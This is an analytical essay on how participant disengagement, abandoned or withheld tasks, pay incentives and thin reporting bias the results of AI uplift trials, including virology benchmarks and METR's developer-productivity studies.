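Moderate disengagement without AI could have inflated the effect noticeably. Disengagement could account for the whole effect only if people gave up on nearly three-quarters of their attempts without AI and on none with it.

Several details make such extreme disengagement unlikely. The same ten people answered most of the written questions in both conditions, so a participant who made little effort would have lowered both scores. But participants always knew which condition they were in and may have tried less on the days without AI. Control scores stayed mostly flat between checkpoints, which suggests that more time would have added little, but this is weak evidence because scores would also have stayed flat if participants had stopped trying.

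The best evidence comes from the longest task, a virology design problem that could take 13 hours. Everyone received the scientific paper that the problem was based on. People without AI averaged 58%, and people with it averaged 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. If people without AI generally gave up, they should have done badly here as well. On one of the coding tasks, participants from the same technical group scored 17% without AI and 78% with it. These results are consistent with AI helping most when people lack the information they need. But only about 15 people attempted each of these tasks, and they were not the people who answered the written questions.

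A low score does not show whether a participant tried. On the Virology Capabilities Test, people without AI scored 5.1%. Participants had to mark every true statement in a list of 4 to 10, so a random guesser would be right about 6% of the time on the shortest lists and 0.1% on the longest. Someone who worked for an hour could easily get the same score as someone who clicked at random. Zhang and colleagues also measured partial credit by counting how many changes an answer needed to be correct, and people with AI did better on this measure at every checkpoint. Comparing the control group's partial credit with that of random answers could also help to separate honest attempts from guesses.

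Other signs of effort would be misleading. Responses written with AI were about 38 words longer, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that they often contained text from the model. They also coded participants' notes and found that nearly everyone in the control condition did independent research at least once. Those participants were not completely idle, but a single search would have been enough to count.

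A graph in the paper also shows the average score of the top-scoring half of each group, on the benchmarks where the researchers had results for experts and for AI alone. This is useful to anyone who worries mainly about the most capable misusers, but it does not isolate the people who tried. If fewer than half of a group were disengaged and they scored worst, taking the top half would remove them, along with some people who worked hard and got the answers wrong.

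Low effort in the AI condition might even have raised scores. On two of the benchmarks, the best AI model working alone scored 49% and 61%, while novices with AI averaged 25% and 42%. A participant who copied the best model's answers would have beaten those averages. Most people didn't do this consistently, since 83% of those with AI tried to verify its output at least once. On a test like this, excluding people for copying might well remove some of the highest scorers.

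### Developers who did not want to work without AI

METR paid developers to work on their own open-source projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI on it. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The second study, which began in August 2025, covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. For this study, METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

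This time, many developers resisted working without AI, and some declined to join. Among those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

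If developers withhold tasks before assignment, the remaining tasks are still comparable, but the result applies only to tasks they were willing to do without AI, which are probably those where AI helps least. Abandoning a task after assignment makes the comparison itself unfair.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns ten tasks to each condition, and every task takes 2 hours with AI. Without AI, eight tasks would take 2 hours each and two would take 20 hours each, an average of 5.6 hours. AI would therefore save 64% of the time. If the developer abandons the two 20-hour tasks, the remaining eight average 2 hours, and AI seems to save no time.

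METR estimated that returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). It thinks these figures probably underestimate the true gain and are very weak evidence of its size. It considers the withheld tasks and missing developers the main problem, and the unfinished tasks less severe. That may be right about the numbers, but it would help to know how many tasks people abandoned in each condition, so that researchers could recalculate the result with long completion times filled in for those tasks.

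Half-hearted work would push the estimate the other way. If someone works slowly because AI is not allowed, the task takes longer and AI looks more useful. An hourly fee does nothing to discourage this, although developers working on their own projects have other reasons to work quickly. Abandoned tasks and slow work have opposite effects on the estimate, but they may not cancel out.

METR thinks the pay cut probably made refusals more common, but that the main reason was that developers had come to expect more from AI. The design can't separate these explanations, because pay, AI tools and most of the participants all changed between the two studies. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants do not choose. Both should reduce missing work. It also lists the option of assigning each developer to one condition for the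 whole study, which would prevent people from picking tasks by condition but might cause more of them to refuse or leave.

### Smaller trials and developers' reports

The trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had ten participants, all existing employees. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt at a three-day task, as did one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. When people said they were stuck, an expert helped them continue. This kept them working and let the researchers observe more of the task, but it hid how many would have given up without help.

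Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for rich description rather than statistical tests, because participants differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. Ten people are too few for a useful test, but random assignment can handle differences in motivation when there are enough participants. A harder problem arises when the AI itself changes who keeps trying, and describing a few cases cannot measure how often that happens either.

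Their practical advice is more persuasive. They recommend dividing a task into separate segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next, and recording objective measurements in each to show where people stopped making progress. They also advise observers to record what participants do, without guessing at what they think or feel. A note that somebody left early or stopped asking questions is better evidence than a remark that the person seemed bored.

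Two studies from 2024 preceded these trials. RAND, a US research institute, ran a red-team exercise on planning biological attacks, and OpenAI tested whether its models helped people find information relevant to biological threats. Hong and colleagues cite both as earlier work that relied on text-based planning and information retrieval. Low effort is harder to spot in such tasks than in a laboratory, because a chatbot can write a good answer for someone who isn't trying.

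AI developers also run their own trials and describe them in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. If 10 participants are split evenly between two arms, one person giving up can lower an arm's success rate by 20 percentage points.

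It can be hard to find out how such trials worked. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite the Claude 4 system card as an example of a report that omits important details of method because of safety concerns. One researcher they interviewed complained that model cards often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they faced a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise. Without those facts, readers can't judge how hard participants tried. Pay rates and dropout numbers would not help someone planning an attack, so safety is a poor reason to leave them out.

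### How practice compares with the guidance

In an appendix, *STREAM (ChemBio)* provisionally suggests that uplift studies pay an hourly rate that suits the participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching particular milestones. The reports on the two larger biology trials don't describe paying people this way. The laboratory trial offered hourly pay and a completion bonus, which gave people a reason to stay. The question-answering trial paid a flat hourly rate, which gave them a reason to put in hours.

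Both *STREAM (ChemBio)* and Paskov and colleagues warn that performance bonuses can encourage cheating, but the laboratory trial had largely dealt with this problem. Participants worked on site, on devices that blocked AI services for the internet-only arm. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in that arm said they had used AI during the study, and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. With these controls, the researchers could probably have paid participants for reaching milestones without much extra cheating.

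The reporting standards give little attention to effort. For tests that compare an AI model with a human baseline, full compliance with *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to describe participants' incentives and any problems with motivation. That requirement does not extend to uplift trials, where low effort can do more damage because it affects the comparison between the arms. The appendix calls for researchers to monitor and report rule-breaking and contamination, such as AI use in the control group, but this does not cover participants who attend every session and do nothing, because they break no rule.

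Practitioners do not seem to regard low effort as a leading problem. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The researchers grouped the difficulties under ten headings, which include recruitment, skill with AI and changes to models during a study, but not low effort. Motivation comes up mainly under recruitment, because students and professionals who stand in for attackers have different motives from real attackers. The 16 interviewees, most of them in the United States, may have missed the problem, or it may have been less serious in supervised studies than in school tests.

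Some of the interviewees' remedies for cheating would also help with disengagement. One is an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers could also ask then when people stopped trying and why. Some interviewees also favoured removing rule-breakers from the results, but this can bias a comparison if the AI influenced who broke the rules. It would be safer to keep those people in the main analysis and report separately how much excluding them changes the result, as Hong and colleagues did with the four people who used AI.

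Much of the data needed to study effort already exists. Paskov and colleagues note that AI trials produce unusually detailed logs of prompts, tool use and revisions. In the laboratory trial, software recorded which applications participants used and how long each window was active. Hong and colleagues defined engagement as at least one interaction in eight weeks. They could have used these records to set a stricter definition, such as some recorded work on a task in most sessions. Because the software could not record work at the bench, they would also have had to count requests for materials and submitted samples.
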